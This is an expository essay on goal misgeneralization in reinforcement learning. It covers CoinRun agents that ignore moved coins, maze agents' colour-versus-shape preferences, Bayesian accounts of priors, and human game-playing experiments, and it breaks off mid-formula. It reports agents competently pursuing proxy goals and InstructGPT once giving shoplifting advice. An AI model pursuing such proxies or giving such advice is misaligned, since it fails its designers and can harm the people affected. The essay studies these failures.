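# Do human-like inductive biases make agents generalize the way people intended?

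## Inductive biases, intended goals and how they come apart

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalization over another when both fit the data. Every learner needs one, since infinitely many rules fit any finite set of examples. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to earn more of it. Training produces a policy, a learned rule for choosing actions from observations, but the rewards often fit several goals equally well. The intended goal is the one the designer wanted the agent to pursue during and after training. Pursuing a proxy goal earns the same reward in training but later leads to different behavior.

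People bring strong expectations about objects, physics and meaning to the same ambiguous situations, and they seldom seem to need to be told that the shiny thing at the end of a level is the goal of the game. One proposal is therefore that machines given similar expectations will generalize the way people intended.

### The CoinRun experiment

The standard illustration of the problem is CoinRun, a simple platform game that Karl Cobbe and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and must get past fixed and moving obstacles, which kill it on contact, to reach a single coin at the far right. Collecting the coin brings the only reward. A program generates the levels, so trainers can give an agent as many different ones as they like.

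In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps, with the coin always at the right end, next to a wall. The agents became good at the game. When the experimenters then moved the coin to a random reachable spot, the agents still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

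The clearest numbers come from Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, who repeated the training and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. That looks like a majority for the intended goal until one sees the baseline. A crude policy that cycles at random among moving right, jumping right and moving down and right got the coin 55.50% of the time, because coins often lie in the path of anything travelling rightward. The remaining 3.63 points may reflect nothing more than the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level the agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall forever, with the coin visible behind it. (Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, so their rates and these are not directly comparable.)

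In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) replicated the experiment with a different training algorithm and then made the coin invisible. The agent's average reward hardly changed, which suggests that it had been hitting coins by accident. However, Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed the coin slightly less often than a policy blind to it would, so agents from some training runs may still be weakly drawn to the coin.

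"Go right" is only a guess at what the agents had learned, since "go to the wall" fits the training levels just as well. To separate the two, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just short of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. The same reward signal had therefore produced one proxy in the agent's behavior and another in its critic.

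When the experimenters placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, far more agents went for the coin at test, and more randomization helped further. Shah and colleagues found that scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to reach coins anywhere. A level with a moved coin is a separating example, a situation in which the intended goal and a proxy call for different actions.

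Other environments need more separating levels, where the proxy and the intended goal call for different behavior. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, then repeated the training with the cheese placed in gradually larger regions around that corner. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied the share of separating levels in three grid worlds. With standard training, agents in two of them pursued the proxy until separating levels made up about 10% of the training set, while 1% was enough in the third. Rarity matters because, by a theorem in the same paper, a policy that fails in every separating level loses at most the share of such levels in training, if scores run from 0 to 1. So when 1% of levels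 are separating, training that only gets within 2% of the best possible score may stop at a policy that pursues the wrong goal.

### Goal misgeneralization and its neighbours

Researchers call the CoinRun result goal misgeneralization, which means that an agent competently pursues a proxy goal in new situations even though its training reward was correct. Shah and colleagues define it for any learning system as a case where, in a new situation, the model still has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour fits some other goal and not the intended one. The model has a capability in this sense if a little tuning would get it to do the task well. The definition applies whether or not the network has desires or represents a goal internally.

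Goal misgeneralization excludes cases where the agent fails to act competently. In one example from Shah and colleagues, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, and during training a partner bot that knew the order led the way. They then swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed it skilfully through the obstacles and kept collecting penalties, even though it could observe its past rewards. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure because the agent pursued no goal well. The difference matters in practice because an agent that competently pursues a wrong goal can do more damage than an incompetent one. The agent that followed the wrong partner scored far below a random policy.

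Langosco and colleagues turn the distinction into a calculation. They compare how probable an agent's path through an environment is if the agent was pursuing one of many possible goals with how probable it is if the agent was following a fixed rule that maps observations to actions without a goal. They define goal misgeneralization as low reward on paths that the goal-seeking explanation fits better. They tested this on paths they constructed in a small grid. A path to the goal's former location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while a path that moved at random until it reached a memorized route had a probability of 0.0674. The definition therefore sorts clear cases correctly, but they say the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments.

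Goal misgeneralization differs from reward misspecification, in which the reward itself is wrong. CoinRun's reward was right, since the agent received it only for collecting coins. Had the designer wanted coins but rewarded reaching the end of the level, an agent that ran past every coin to the end would still have scored well. Langosco and colleagues use the score to distinguish the two faults, because unwanted behaviour scores well under a misspecified reward, while a misgeneralizing agent scores poorly on the reward it was trained with. This test can be hard to apply outside toy environments. InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless, once gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that its tuning contained few harmful questions, so "be informative" fitted the data as well as the intended goal did. But the people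 who rated its answers were told to put helpfulness first, so the ratings themselves may have favoured the bad answer.

### Prior odds and separating examples

Bayes' rule gives the simplest account of why one goal wins when both fit. A prior is an expectation held before seeing the task at hand; in Bayesian terms it is the probability given to a hypothesis before the data. For two hypotheses about what earns the reward, with data *D*,

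$$\frac{P(\text{coin}\mid D)}{P(\text{right}\mid D)}=\frac{P(\text{coin})}{P(\text{right})}\times\frac{P(D\mid\text{coin})}{P(D\mid\text{right})}$$

or in words, posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better one hypothesis predicted the data than the other did.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a learner starts with odds of 1 to 9 for "reach the coin" against "go right". In an ordinary level the coin sits at the right end, and both hypotheses predict the same reward for the same actions. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds are still 1 to 9 even after 100,000 such levels. In a separating example, the coin lies halfway along and the reward arrives when the character touches it. If this outcome is nine times as probable under "reach the coin" as under "go right", the odds become even. A second level of the same sort makes them 9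 to 1.

In general, *k* such examples multiply the starting odds by 9 to the power *k*. A learner that starts at 1 to 729 needs three examples to reach even odds. A learner that starts at 9 to 1, as a person might, is already where the first learner would be after four. The factor of nine assumes some noise in the rewards. If the rewards are never wrong, a single such example rules out "go right".

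The most attractive argument for human-like priors is that a good prior substitutes for separating examples the designer did not think to include. But by the same arithmetic, no amount of success on ordinary levels corrects a bad prior.

### Why gradient training follows this only loosely

Instead of doing this multiplication, neural networks start from random weights, and gradient descent changes them a little at a time in whatever direction improves the score. Researchers have long asked how closely the result matches Bayesian inference.

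In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained between 10,000 and a million networks on each of several small two-way classification tasks and counted how often training reached each solution. They then estimated how often each solution would appear among randomly chosen weights that fit the training data. The two frequencies agreed closely, with smaller differences depending on settings such as the optimizer and batch size. This suggests that most of a network's inductive bias is already present in its architecture before training starts.

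Later work suggests that training matches Bayesian sampling less closely. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, favour a weaker, related idea but think the strict claim that training samples from the Bayesian posterior is probably false for real networks. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, find that late training resembles a softened posterior restricted to solutions the search can reach from its current position. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) notes that gradient descent can get stuck along flat directions where a Bayesian learner would not.

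The order of training also affects what a neural network learns. Bayes' rule gives the same result whatever order the evidence comes in, but training a network on batch A and then batch B leaves different weights from training on B and then A. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) starts from this point. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested whether order also affects goals. They trained maze agents to seek one coloured shape and then another. Preferences from the first stage persisted through the second, and when the two targets shared a feature, the agent's existing preference for that feature hindered learning of the new one. Reversing the stages could change the agent's final preferences. However, a predictive model that ignored order did nearly as well as their own, so order accounts for a small part of the variation.

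A Bayesian learner responds to the number of separating examples, however many ordinary ones surround them. The invented learner above needed two, while 2% of 100,000 CoinRun levels is 2,000. Langosco and colleagues tried no smaller share, so fewer might have been enough. But in two of the grid worlds that Abdel Sadek and colleagues built, a 1% share was not enough, even though the program kept generating new levels throughout training. That many separating examples would have outweighed any sensible Bayesian prior.

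The nearest thing to a Bayesian theory of such agents comes from Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. They define a posterior over policies and prove that, after *n* episodes, each family of similar policies carries a cost of roughly

$$nG+\lambda\log n$$

where *G* is regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward, and λ measures how complex the policy is as the network encodes it. Lower cost means more posterior probability. While *n* is small a simple policy can beat a better but more complex one; as *n* grows, regret dominates. Their test case was a mouse in a grid whose cheese often lay in the top left corner. A network under ordinary gradient training first moved up and left with equal probability, then headed for the corner region, taking the cheese if it could do so on the way, and at last went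 directly to the cheese.

The formula changes the worked example in one respect. On ordinary CoinRun levels, "reach the coin" and "go right" have equal regret, so only the complexity term separates them, and that term grows with *n*. If "go right" is the simpler policy, more ordinary levels slowly shift the odds further toward it. Whether gradient training follows the formula in detail is an open problem, as Elliott and colleagues acknowledge.

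### Knowing the world and knowing what someone wants

A person who starts playing CoinRun already has an object prior, the expectation that the world is made of distinct, lasting things worth attending to, so they see the coin as a single object that stays the same wherever it is placed. They also have a physics prior, the expectation that things fall, and that they block, support and push one another, in familiar ways. This lets the player predict what will happen if they step off a ledge without having to try it. Finally, they have a semantic prior, an expectation about what a thing is for or worth based on its appearance or name, such as that coins are good and lava is bad.

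Some of this begins in infancy. The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke proposed that infants have core knowledge, a handful of early-developing systems for representing objects, agents, number and space. Infants expect an object to hold together, to move along an unbroken path and to affect other objects only through contact. They also expect agents to act toward goals, but this expectation doesn't specify which goals. Core knowledge doesn't include the idea that coins are worth collecting in platform games, which people learn from other people.

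A learner may share our expectations about how the world works without sharing our expectations about what its designer wanted. Langosco and colleagues draw a related distinction when they say that capabilities correspond roughly to understanding an environment's dynamics, and goals to understanding its reward. Object and physics priors concern the dynamics. Even if a CoinRun agent understood coins, walls and gravity perfectly, the goals of getting the coin and reaching the end of the level would both still fit every training level.

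If the designer had instead wanted the character to reach the end of each level, and had put the coin there as a marker, the training levels and rewards would be the same. But a player who turned back for a moved coin would then be misgeneralizing. A semantic prior comes closer to the designer's wishes than an object prior does, because designers and players share conventions about coins, but it helps only as long as the designer follows those conventions.

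Shah and colleagues give an example in which an assistant has an accurate picture of the world but can still learn the wrong goal. The assistant learns to book flights by watching Alice choose. Twice she takes a non-stop night flight over alternatives that all include a stop. The assistant describes flights by exactly the three features Alice cares about, which are price, number of stops and whether the flight is at night, and it looks for weights on them that explain her choices. Her true weights are −1, −5 and −3, meaning that she dislikes paying, stops and night flights. But weights of 1, −5 and 2 explain her choices just as well, and an assistant that settles on those concludes that Alice enjoys expensive night flights. Given a new list of flights, it books the one she would like least. The assistant lacked the expectation that people would rather pay less, which is a fact about what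 people want and could not have come from a better model of aeroplanes.

### What human-like priors might achieve

Langosco and colleagues observe that when training does not determine the goal, misgeneralization is unavoidable if the learner's inductive biases do not match the intended behaviour. It is disputed how far human-like biases would, conversely, lead the learner to the intended goal.

The strong claim is that an agent with human-like priors, which divides up the world as people do, will pursue the goals people intended. To support this claim, such agents would have to choose the intended goal over a proxy almost every time, across different kinds of tasks, in cases absent from training where the two goals lead to different behavior. Some of the tasks should be ones where the designer wanted something other than what familiar cues suggest. A single well-documented agent that has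 these priors, performs competently and still pursues a proxy would be strong evidence against the claim.

The weaker claim is that shared priors make intended goals more likely. In the Bayesian picture, they improve the starting odds, so the agent needs fewer examples that separate the intended goal from the alternatives. To support this claim, an experiment should compare agents that differ only in their priors, with the same reward and training levels, and find that those with human-like priors pursue the intended goal more often. The experiment also has to equalize competence or measure it separately, because an agent that merely survives longer will run into more coins, as the 59.13% in CoinRun shows.

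The rival claim is that human-like priors only change which errors occur. For example, an agent might have a 10% chance of learning "reach the coin", an 80% chance of learning "go right" and a 10% chance of learning "touch anything round and yellow". An object prior might swap the last two figures and leave the first unchanged. On levels with a moved coin, the new agent would seem much better, because touching round yellow things also leads it to the coin. Adding a yellow wheel that gives no reward would reveal that it was no more likely to have learned the intended goal. The rival claim would therefore be supported if the rate of intended behaviour stayed the same while the mix of proxies changed. Detecting this requires several kinds of example, each separating a different proxy from the intended goal.

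## People playing a platform game with familiar cues removed

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tested how much people rely on such expectations. They built a small platform game, then redrew it so that particular expectations stopped working, one at a time. The player crosses platforms and climbs ladders, avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature, to fetch a key and carry it to a door. Reaching the door with the key ends the game and brings the only reward. Touching the creature, jumping on the spikes or falling off the lowest platform resets the game.

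For each version, the researchers recruited 120 new people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. The players knew to use the arrow keys and finish as fast as possible, but nobody told them what finishing involved. They had up to 30 minutes and earned $1 if they completed the game. The rewards and the shortest route to the door were the same in every version.

| Version | What changed | Minutes | Deaths | States visited |
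|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Meaning masked | Objects and ladders became blocks of plain colour | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Meaning reversed | Dangers looked like treats, and useful things looked dangerous | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Objects hidden | As in "meaning masked", plus coloured decoy blocks over every platform space | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| Affordances masked | Textures like those of platforms and ladders filled the empty space | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
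| Similarity removed | As in "affordances masked", plus a different look for every platform and ladder | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Odd ladders | Climbing needed alternating left and right presses | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Gravity rotated | The whole picture turned by 90 degrees, so things fell sideways | about 3 | more than original | more than original |
| Arrow keys reversed | Left moved right, up moved down, and so on | about 3 | more than original | more than original |
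| All object cues removed | Meaning, objects, affordances and similarity all masked | about 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

An affordance is an action that an object visibly allows, such as standing on a platform or climbing a ladder. "States" are the distinct game situations a player passed through, so a higher count means the player wandered more.

The 20-minute figure is probably too low. So many people gave up on that version that the researchers raised the pay to $2.25, and the 30-minute limit cut off the slowest players. Many participants said they could solve it only by memorizing it, even though gravity and the controls still worked normally. The researchers also made a version that added reversed gravity and scrambled keys, and they struggled to finish it themselves even after hundreds of rounds of an earlier version.

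### How meaning gives the goal away

Slow play alone is weak evidence about people's goals. People died more than three times as often when the objects' meanings were masked, so some of the extra time came from not recognizing spikes. Dubey and colleagues therefore looked at the order in which people reached objects. In the original game, the key and the door are both in plain view, and nearly all players went to the key first. With the meanings masked, only 42 of 120 did. Players of the masked game also spent a larger share of their playing time between taking the key and reaching the door, which suggests that many didn't know they had picked up anything useful.

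This is the semantic prior at work on the reward and not only on the dynamics. Nothing in the physics of the game connects a key to a door. The connection is a convention that the designer and the players share, and it let players infer the structure of the reward before they had received any. (How many people would reach the key first while wandering with no idea of the goal depends on the layout, and the paper gives no baseline for it. The contrast with "nearly all" is large enough that this hardly matters.)

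In the version with reversed meanings, the creature and the spikes looked like coins and ice cream, the ladder looked like fire, and the key and door looked like spikes and enemies. People took 6.1 minutes, significantly longer than the 4.3 minutes they needed when the objects were blocks with no meaning. Players who see reversed pictures start with prior odds against the truth about which objects to seek out, so they need extra evidence just to reach the roughly undecided state in which players who see plain blocks begin.

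The two kinds of misleading picture probably don't slow players equally. A player who believes that ice cream is good walks into it, dies and learns that it is harmful, but one who believes that the door is an enemy avoids it and so never gets the evidence that would correct the belief. Dubey and colleagues reversed both kinds at once, so their data can't show how much of the delay each kind caused.

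### The ranking of priors

Dubey and colleagues use these times to rank the object priors. The most important is the expectation that visibly distinct things are worth going to, which turns each one into a subgoal for exploration. The expectation that things that look alike behave alike ranks second. Meaning and affordances tie for third, since masking either one hurt performance about equally, and knowing how to handle a particular object comes last. They point out that infants acquire the same knowledge in a similar order. Babies already have a basic notion of objects at two months, and they begin to group things by similarity at three to five months. They can quickly recognize individual objects and tell a walkable step from a cliff at around 18 months or later.

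The top of the ranking depends on how the effect is measured, because the versions are nested. The game with hidden objects also had no meanings, and the game without similarity also had no affordances. Masking meaning added 2.5 minutes to a game that took 1.8, and hiding objects added 3.4 minutes to a game that already took 4.3. Hiding objects had the larger effect in added minutes, but masking meaning had the larger proportional effect, multiplying the playing time by 2.4, compared with a factor of 1.8 for hiding objects.

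### Whether the redrawn games were simply harder to see

Random textures might slow down any player, with or without priors. To test this, Dubey and colleagues gave similar redrawings to a reinforcement learning agent that started with no knowledge of the world. Ordinary methods failed because the only reward came at the very end, and an agent almost never reaches such a reward by chance. They instead used a curiosity-driven agent, which gets an internal bonus for reaching outcomes it predicts poorly. This agent also failed at the main game, so they tested it on a smaller one in which a robot has to reach a princess. Forty people had finished this smaller game in just under a minute, with about 3,000 key presses. Another forty took more than twice as long when new textures removed the familiar cues. The agent needed about 4 million actions both with the original textures and with the new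 ones.

Masking meaning, objects or affordances did not significantly affect the agent's performance, but removing visual similarity nearly doubled the number of actions it needed. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to the agent's convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors everywhere in the image. This architecture already contains the visual similarity prior, because what the network learns about one brick platform carries over to every other platform that looks the same.

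The control modestly supports the paper's interpretation that people slowed down because they lost priors. The averages come from five training runs per version and include only runs that succeeded. With so few runs, a moderate slowdown in the agent could easily have gone unnoticed. The agent's game was also much smaller than the one people played.

In a follow-up, *Human-level but not human-like*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues had people play a game that showed only their own position. The players solved it much faster than a game whose graphics prevented them from using their visual priors. Some of the 20 minutes, the largest number in the table, may therefore come from trying to interpret unhelpful graphics, in addition to lacking information. A deep reinforcement learning agent likewise solved a game faster when it received only its own location than when it also received the image.

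### Other games without familiar meanings

No later experiment with people repeats the key-and-door game exactly, but several remove meaningful cues from other games, and the size of the effect varies greatly.

An earlier experiment found no effect. In *Human Learning in Atari*, Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017) blurred the birds, fish, crabs and clams in the Atari game Frostbite so that players could see only that something was there. In their first round, the 63 people who played the blurred version averaged 417 points and the 71 who played the normal version averaged 356, a difference well within chance. Reading the original instruction manual, which explained the goal and the role of each object, raised the average to 1,848.

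The two results are compatible if familiar cues help only to the extent that objects in the game behave the way they look. Tsividis and colleagues note that a bird could just as well be food as a threat, and that birds in Frostbite push the player around, which no real bird could do to a person. A newcomer therefore learns almost nothing from recognizing a bird, whereas keys and doors in the other game behave exactly as one would guess. The Frostbite test was also easier on players, because the water, ice floes and igloos remained recognizable and players could also learn from the points awarded along the way.

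At the other extreme are games whose rules depend almost entirely on what the items mean. *Semantic knowledge guides innovation and drives cultural evolution* (Yaman, Tian and Lindström, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,243 people combined items such as stones and branches to make new ones, such as a stone axe. Some saw pictures of the items and others saw abstract symbols, but the recipes were the same. The researchers matched the two sets of images for visual distinctiveness. This is a more direct way to address the concern that one set was harder to see than comparing people with a learning agent. Working alone, people who saw the pictures clearly outperformed bots that combined items at random. People who saw the symbols did no better than the bots, and relied on other cues, such as how different two symbols looked and which ones they had used recently.

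General intelligence and an intact object prior thus gave no measurable advantage in that task. This is a reason to doubt that the ranking above, which describes one platform game, holds for people in general.

*Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to showing that meaning affects what people aim at. Players combine elements, such as fire and earth to make lava, and each success adds an element they can use again. Ninety-seven people played with ordinary names and pictures, and another 98 played the same game with scrambled pictures and nonsense names such as "Vode". Players who could understand the elements preferred combinations likely to produce elements usable in many further combinations. The researchers found no sign of this preference in the other group, who only tended toward elements they had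 seldom tried. Both groups earned money for new elements, so their aims differed even though their incentive was the same.

In that experiment, players with meaningful elements found 89 elements, against 27.5 for the other group, but they also made more attempts, averaging 466 against 159. Per attempt, the two groups found about 0.19 and 0.17 elements, so much of the gap in totals reflects how soon people got bored or gave up, although later discoveries are presumably harder to make.

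Some researchers now routinely remove familiar cues from games. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021) showed people every object as a block of one colour and shuffled the colours between players. The same method works on machines. *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026) swapped the sprites in the frames that a vision-language model scored, and researchers can rename the objects in a text game.

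In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) asked people to think aloud while playing the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of abstract coloured grids with no instructions and no stated goal. They kept 144 completed games from 64 players. In 57 of 1,425 cases, or 4.0%, a player understood a mechanism before it first operated. One of these players correctly guessed that a green square at the end of a path was the goal and headed for it. The true share is likely higher because speech lags behind thought, but players evidently had to find most things out by playing.

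Even with familiar cues removed, players compared something on the screen to knowledge from outside the game in 37 of the 144 games (25.7%). One player thought an object was a teleporting pipe like those in Mario games, tried it, and dropped the idea when it didn't teleport them. Liu and colleagues recorded 15 wrong beliefs that players had accepted as settled, and players later corrected 11 of them. The collection contains only completed games, so it leaves out anyone whose mistaken analogy stopped them from finishing.

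### Speed of learning and choice of goal

All of these experiments measure how people search for a goal or rule while they are still getting feedback, whereas goal misgeneralization appears after training ends. In the key-and-door game, the reward came only for taking the key to the door, so nobody could finish by pursuing a proxy goal. Completion time therefore measures how long people took to find the intended goal. A closer human counterpart to CoinRun would have people finish many levels with a princess at the far right, then move her to the middle and test whether they stop when they reach her.

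The results do bear on the weaker claim about human-like priors. When the game's designer followed convention, people's priors spared them a lot of trial and error, as better starting odds should. The same priors slowed people down when the pictures reversed the convention.

A small experiment at the end of the 2018 paper bears more directly on how people choose between goals. Dubey and colleagues made a very simple game with a robot, a princess and several rewards hidden in space that looked empty. Reaching the princess ended the game. The thirty people who played it assumed at once that she was the goal, went directly to her and missed the hidden rewards. Over 30 runs, an agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

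The people scored badly, but the random agent's score did not reflect any better grasp of what the designer wanted. It ran into hidden rewards without aiming for them, just as a crude policy of moving right ran into more than half of the displaced coins in CoinRun. A person who sees one princess on an otherwise empty screen has good reason to think that reaching her is the goal, because that is the goal in almost every game that looks like this.

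Research on teaching supports the view that such a narrow search can be reasonable. In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues gave 85 preschoolers a toy with four hidden functions. It could squeak, light up, play notes and show a reversed reflection. When an adult who evidently knew the toy demonstrated the squeak and said that this was how it worked, children found an average of 0.72 other functions out of three. When the adult gave the same demonstration but broke off to attend to something else, they found 1.3. Bonawitz and colleagues explain the difference with Bayes' rule. A helpful teacher would have shown every function, so stopping after one is evidence that there are no others, unless something interrupted the teacher. However, in a later experiment with a similar four-function toy, reported in *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*,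 teaching narrowed preschoolers' exploration only when instruction was combined with a demonstration.

A game designer who draws only a princess is like the teacher who shows one function and stops. The players assumed the designer was being helpful, but this designer was deliberately hiding things. Whether the players erred depends on the intended goal. They generalized perfectly if the goal was to reach the princess. If it was to collect as much reward as possible, these 30 people pursued a proxy competently and without hesitation, despite having a full set of human priors.

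On the second reading, the designer wants something other than what the familiar cues suggest, and the strong claim has to hold in such cases. But this is only one toy game, designed to mislead players. They also had no chance to notice their mistake, because the rewards were invisible and the game ended when they touched the princess. In the game with reversed meanings, players could try again after each death, and they eventually climbed the fire and walked up to the enemy that was really a door.

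## Maze agents choosing between the right shape and the right colour

In a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the designer's intention is as hidden as it was in the princess game, but the player is a trained network. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line, placed at random in each maze, then put it in mazes with a red line and a yellow gem. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the red line to reach it. Because the line's position had varied during training, the agent could not have been heading for a familiar place, as the CoinRun agent was, and had to go by what the object looked like.

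If the designer wanted the agent to reach lines, choosing a yellow gem over a red line is goal misgeneralization. But the training reward did not distinguish that goal from reaching yellow objects. Every training level contained one object, a yellow line, so the same moves earned the same reward under either goal. No level contained both a red line and a yellow gem with a reward on only one of them, which would have separated the two goals. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the remedy may be more varied training or a different inductive bias.

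### How children extend a name

Developmental psychology offers a candidate for that bias. In 1988 Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed young children a small blue wooden U and told them, "This is a dax." According to Scientific American's *For Word Learning, Size Matters If You're A Dog*, they then brought out seven more toys. Some had the same shape but a different size, some were made of cloth or sponge, and some matched in size and texture but not in shape. The researchers either asked whether each toy was a dax or held up two toys and asked which one was.

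*Reproducibility and a Unifying Explanation*, a review of thirty years of research by Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues, reports that by about the age of two, children pick a toy that matches another in shape over one that matches it in material or size. Psychologists call this the shape bias. Children also favour shape over colour. The first experiment was weak by today's statistical standards, but the reviewers consider the effect robust. A child who learned that the yellow line was a dax would presumably call the red line a dax too, as a designer who wanted lines would have intended.

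Children's preference for shape depends heavily on hearing a word, and the maze agent hears none. As *Seeing the Forest but Naming the Trees* notes, young children do not show the same bias when an adult shows them an object and asks them "to find one that matches". The kind of word also matters. *Perception, ontology, and word meaning* (Soja, Carey and Spelke, 1992) reports experiments by Landau and colleagues in which children, by age three, extended a count noun by shape but an adjective by colour or texture. Kucker and colleagues describe an effect of setting, in which 16-month-olds paid more attention to material when they sat in a highchair, where they usually encounter applesauce and other things without a fixed shape.

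### A hundred agents from the same recipe

The agent's preference for the gem is less certain than the 89% figure makes it seem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, looked at the images the agent received, which the software had shrunk from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64. In a sample of levels, the line vanished in about half and the gem in about a fifth. The gem was also a slightly different yellow from the training line, and the red line had a few yellow pixels.

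The agent sometimes could not see the line, but that can explain only part of the result. Even if it took the gem in every such trial, it must also have taken the gem in roughly 78% of the trials in which the line was visible to reach 89% overall.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler maze to get a cleaner test. It was always five squares by five and had no dead ends, so the agent could reach either object without crossing the other. The objects came in pure colours. Training an agent took 40 minutes of computing instead of 40 hours, so they could train 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights and the levels it sees.

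Each agent was tested for capability and preference on 1,000 new levels. Capability was the average number of steps to reach an object, about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for one moving at random. Preference was the share of levels in which the agent reached a given object first. An agent heading for one object accidentally steps on an invisible second object about 20% of the time, so 80% counted as a full preference.

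Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the gem and several had no preference, though they found their way equally well. Surprisingly, when Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same trained agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. Changing only the line's colour made many agents look as if they cared about shape. With a blue line, some agents no longer navigated competently.

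### Three greyscale pictures

The explanation is that the agent receives colour as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow appears as high numbers in both the red and green grids, so an agent can find a yellow line using either grid or both, and it gets the same reward in each case.

On a black background, a red line appears only in the red grid, while the yellow gem appears in both the red and green grids. An agent that learned to rely on the green grid can't see the red line, so it goes to the gem, the only object it can see. If the line is green instead, the agent can see both objects, and according to Ramanauskas and Şimşek it then tends to choose the line. An agent that relies on the red grid does the opposite.

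Among 100 new agents trained on black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines were much more alike, which suggests that the coloured textures of the original mazes had favoured one grid. Agents that preferred a green line to a red one often also preferred the yellow gem to the red line. The first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second (*R*² = 0.56), a fairly strong relationship that still leaves much of the variation unexplained.

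Shape still matters under this explanation. A green line and a yellow gem are equally bright in the green grid, so the most obvious difference left for an agent using that grid is their shape. An agent that reliably picks the line seems to have learned something about lines. Agent 8894 (agents are named after their seeds) preferred a green line to a red line and a red line to a yellow gem, as though it ranked objects by shape first and colour second.

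Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents to reach a red line on black, which shows up only in the red grid. They expected no misgeneralization, but when the agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, they split about evenly. This is hard to explain, because the yellow line looks exactly like the training line in the red grid, so a network that had learned the shape should have gone to it. The researchers have no explanation. The yellow line's green component, which no goal had contained before, may have interfered with recognition in some agents.

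Changing the random seed also occasionally produced an unusual agent. Of 512 agents trained to find a white line, one was highly competent and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A designer who trained a single agent and tested it only on white lines would not have discovered this.

### Preferences over 24 objects

Brown and Young studied colour and shape on a wider scale. Their mazes were eight squares by eight, and the goals were crosses, plusses, diamonds or rings in black, red or blue. They trained 12 agents on one goal each, then trained copies of these on a second goal, which gave 108 agents for their main analysis. For the tests they added two shapes and the colour green, making 24 objects and 276 pairs. Each agent faced every pair in 100 mazes.

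An agent trained to reach one object may not rank other objects consistently. To test whether these agents did, Brown and Young used the Elo system from chess, which gives each competitor a score and converts the gap between two scores into a probability of winning. They fitted the scores on three quarters of the object pairs and tested them on the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent reached more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs. This figure is an average over nearly 300 agents, including some trained with an unrewarded second object in the maze. The agents therefore behaved in unfamiliar mazes as though each object had a fairly stable value, rather than moving at random.

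Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues found, but this depended on the shape. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds. The cross was the most influential feature, and black, the colour of the maze walls, was the least.

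Preferences learned in the first stage could persist strongly after the second. An agent that learned to seek blue diamonds and then red crosses still favoured blue things and diamonds, even though the second stage had contained neither.

### Predicting a preference from the training history

Brown and Young then tried to predict these preferences from the list of training goals alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces an agent's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers and simulates how training would change those numbers.

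It starts by describing an object as a list φ of ten ones and zeros, one for each colour and shape, so a red cross has a one for "red" and a one for "cross". The ten adjustable numbers form a second list, *w*. A fixed grid of numbers *S*, the saliency matrix, determines how easily each feature gains value and how far learning about one feature spills over to another. Together they give the object's value *v* and the probability *p* that the agent reaches it when nothing else is on offer:

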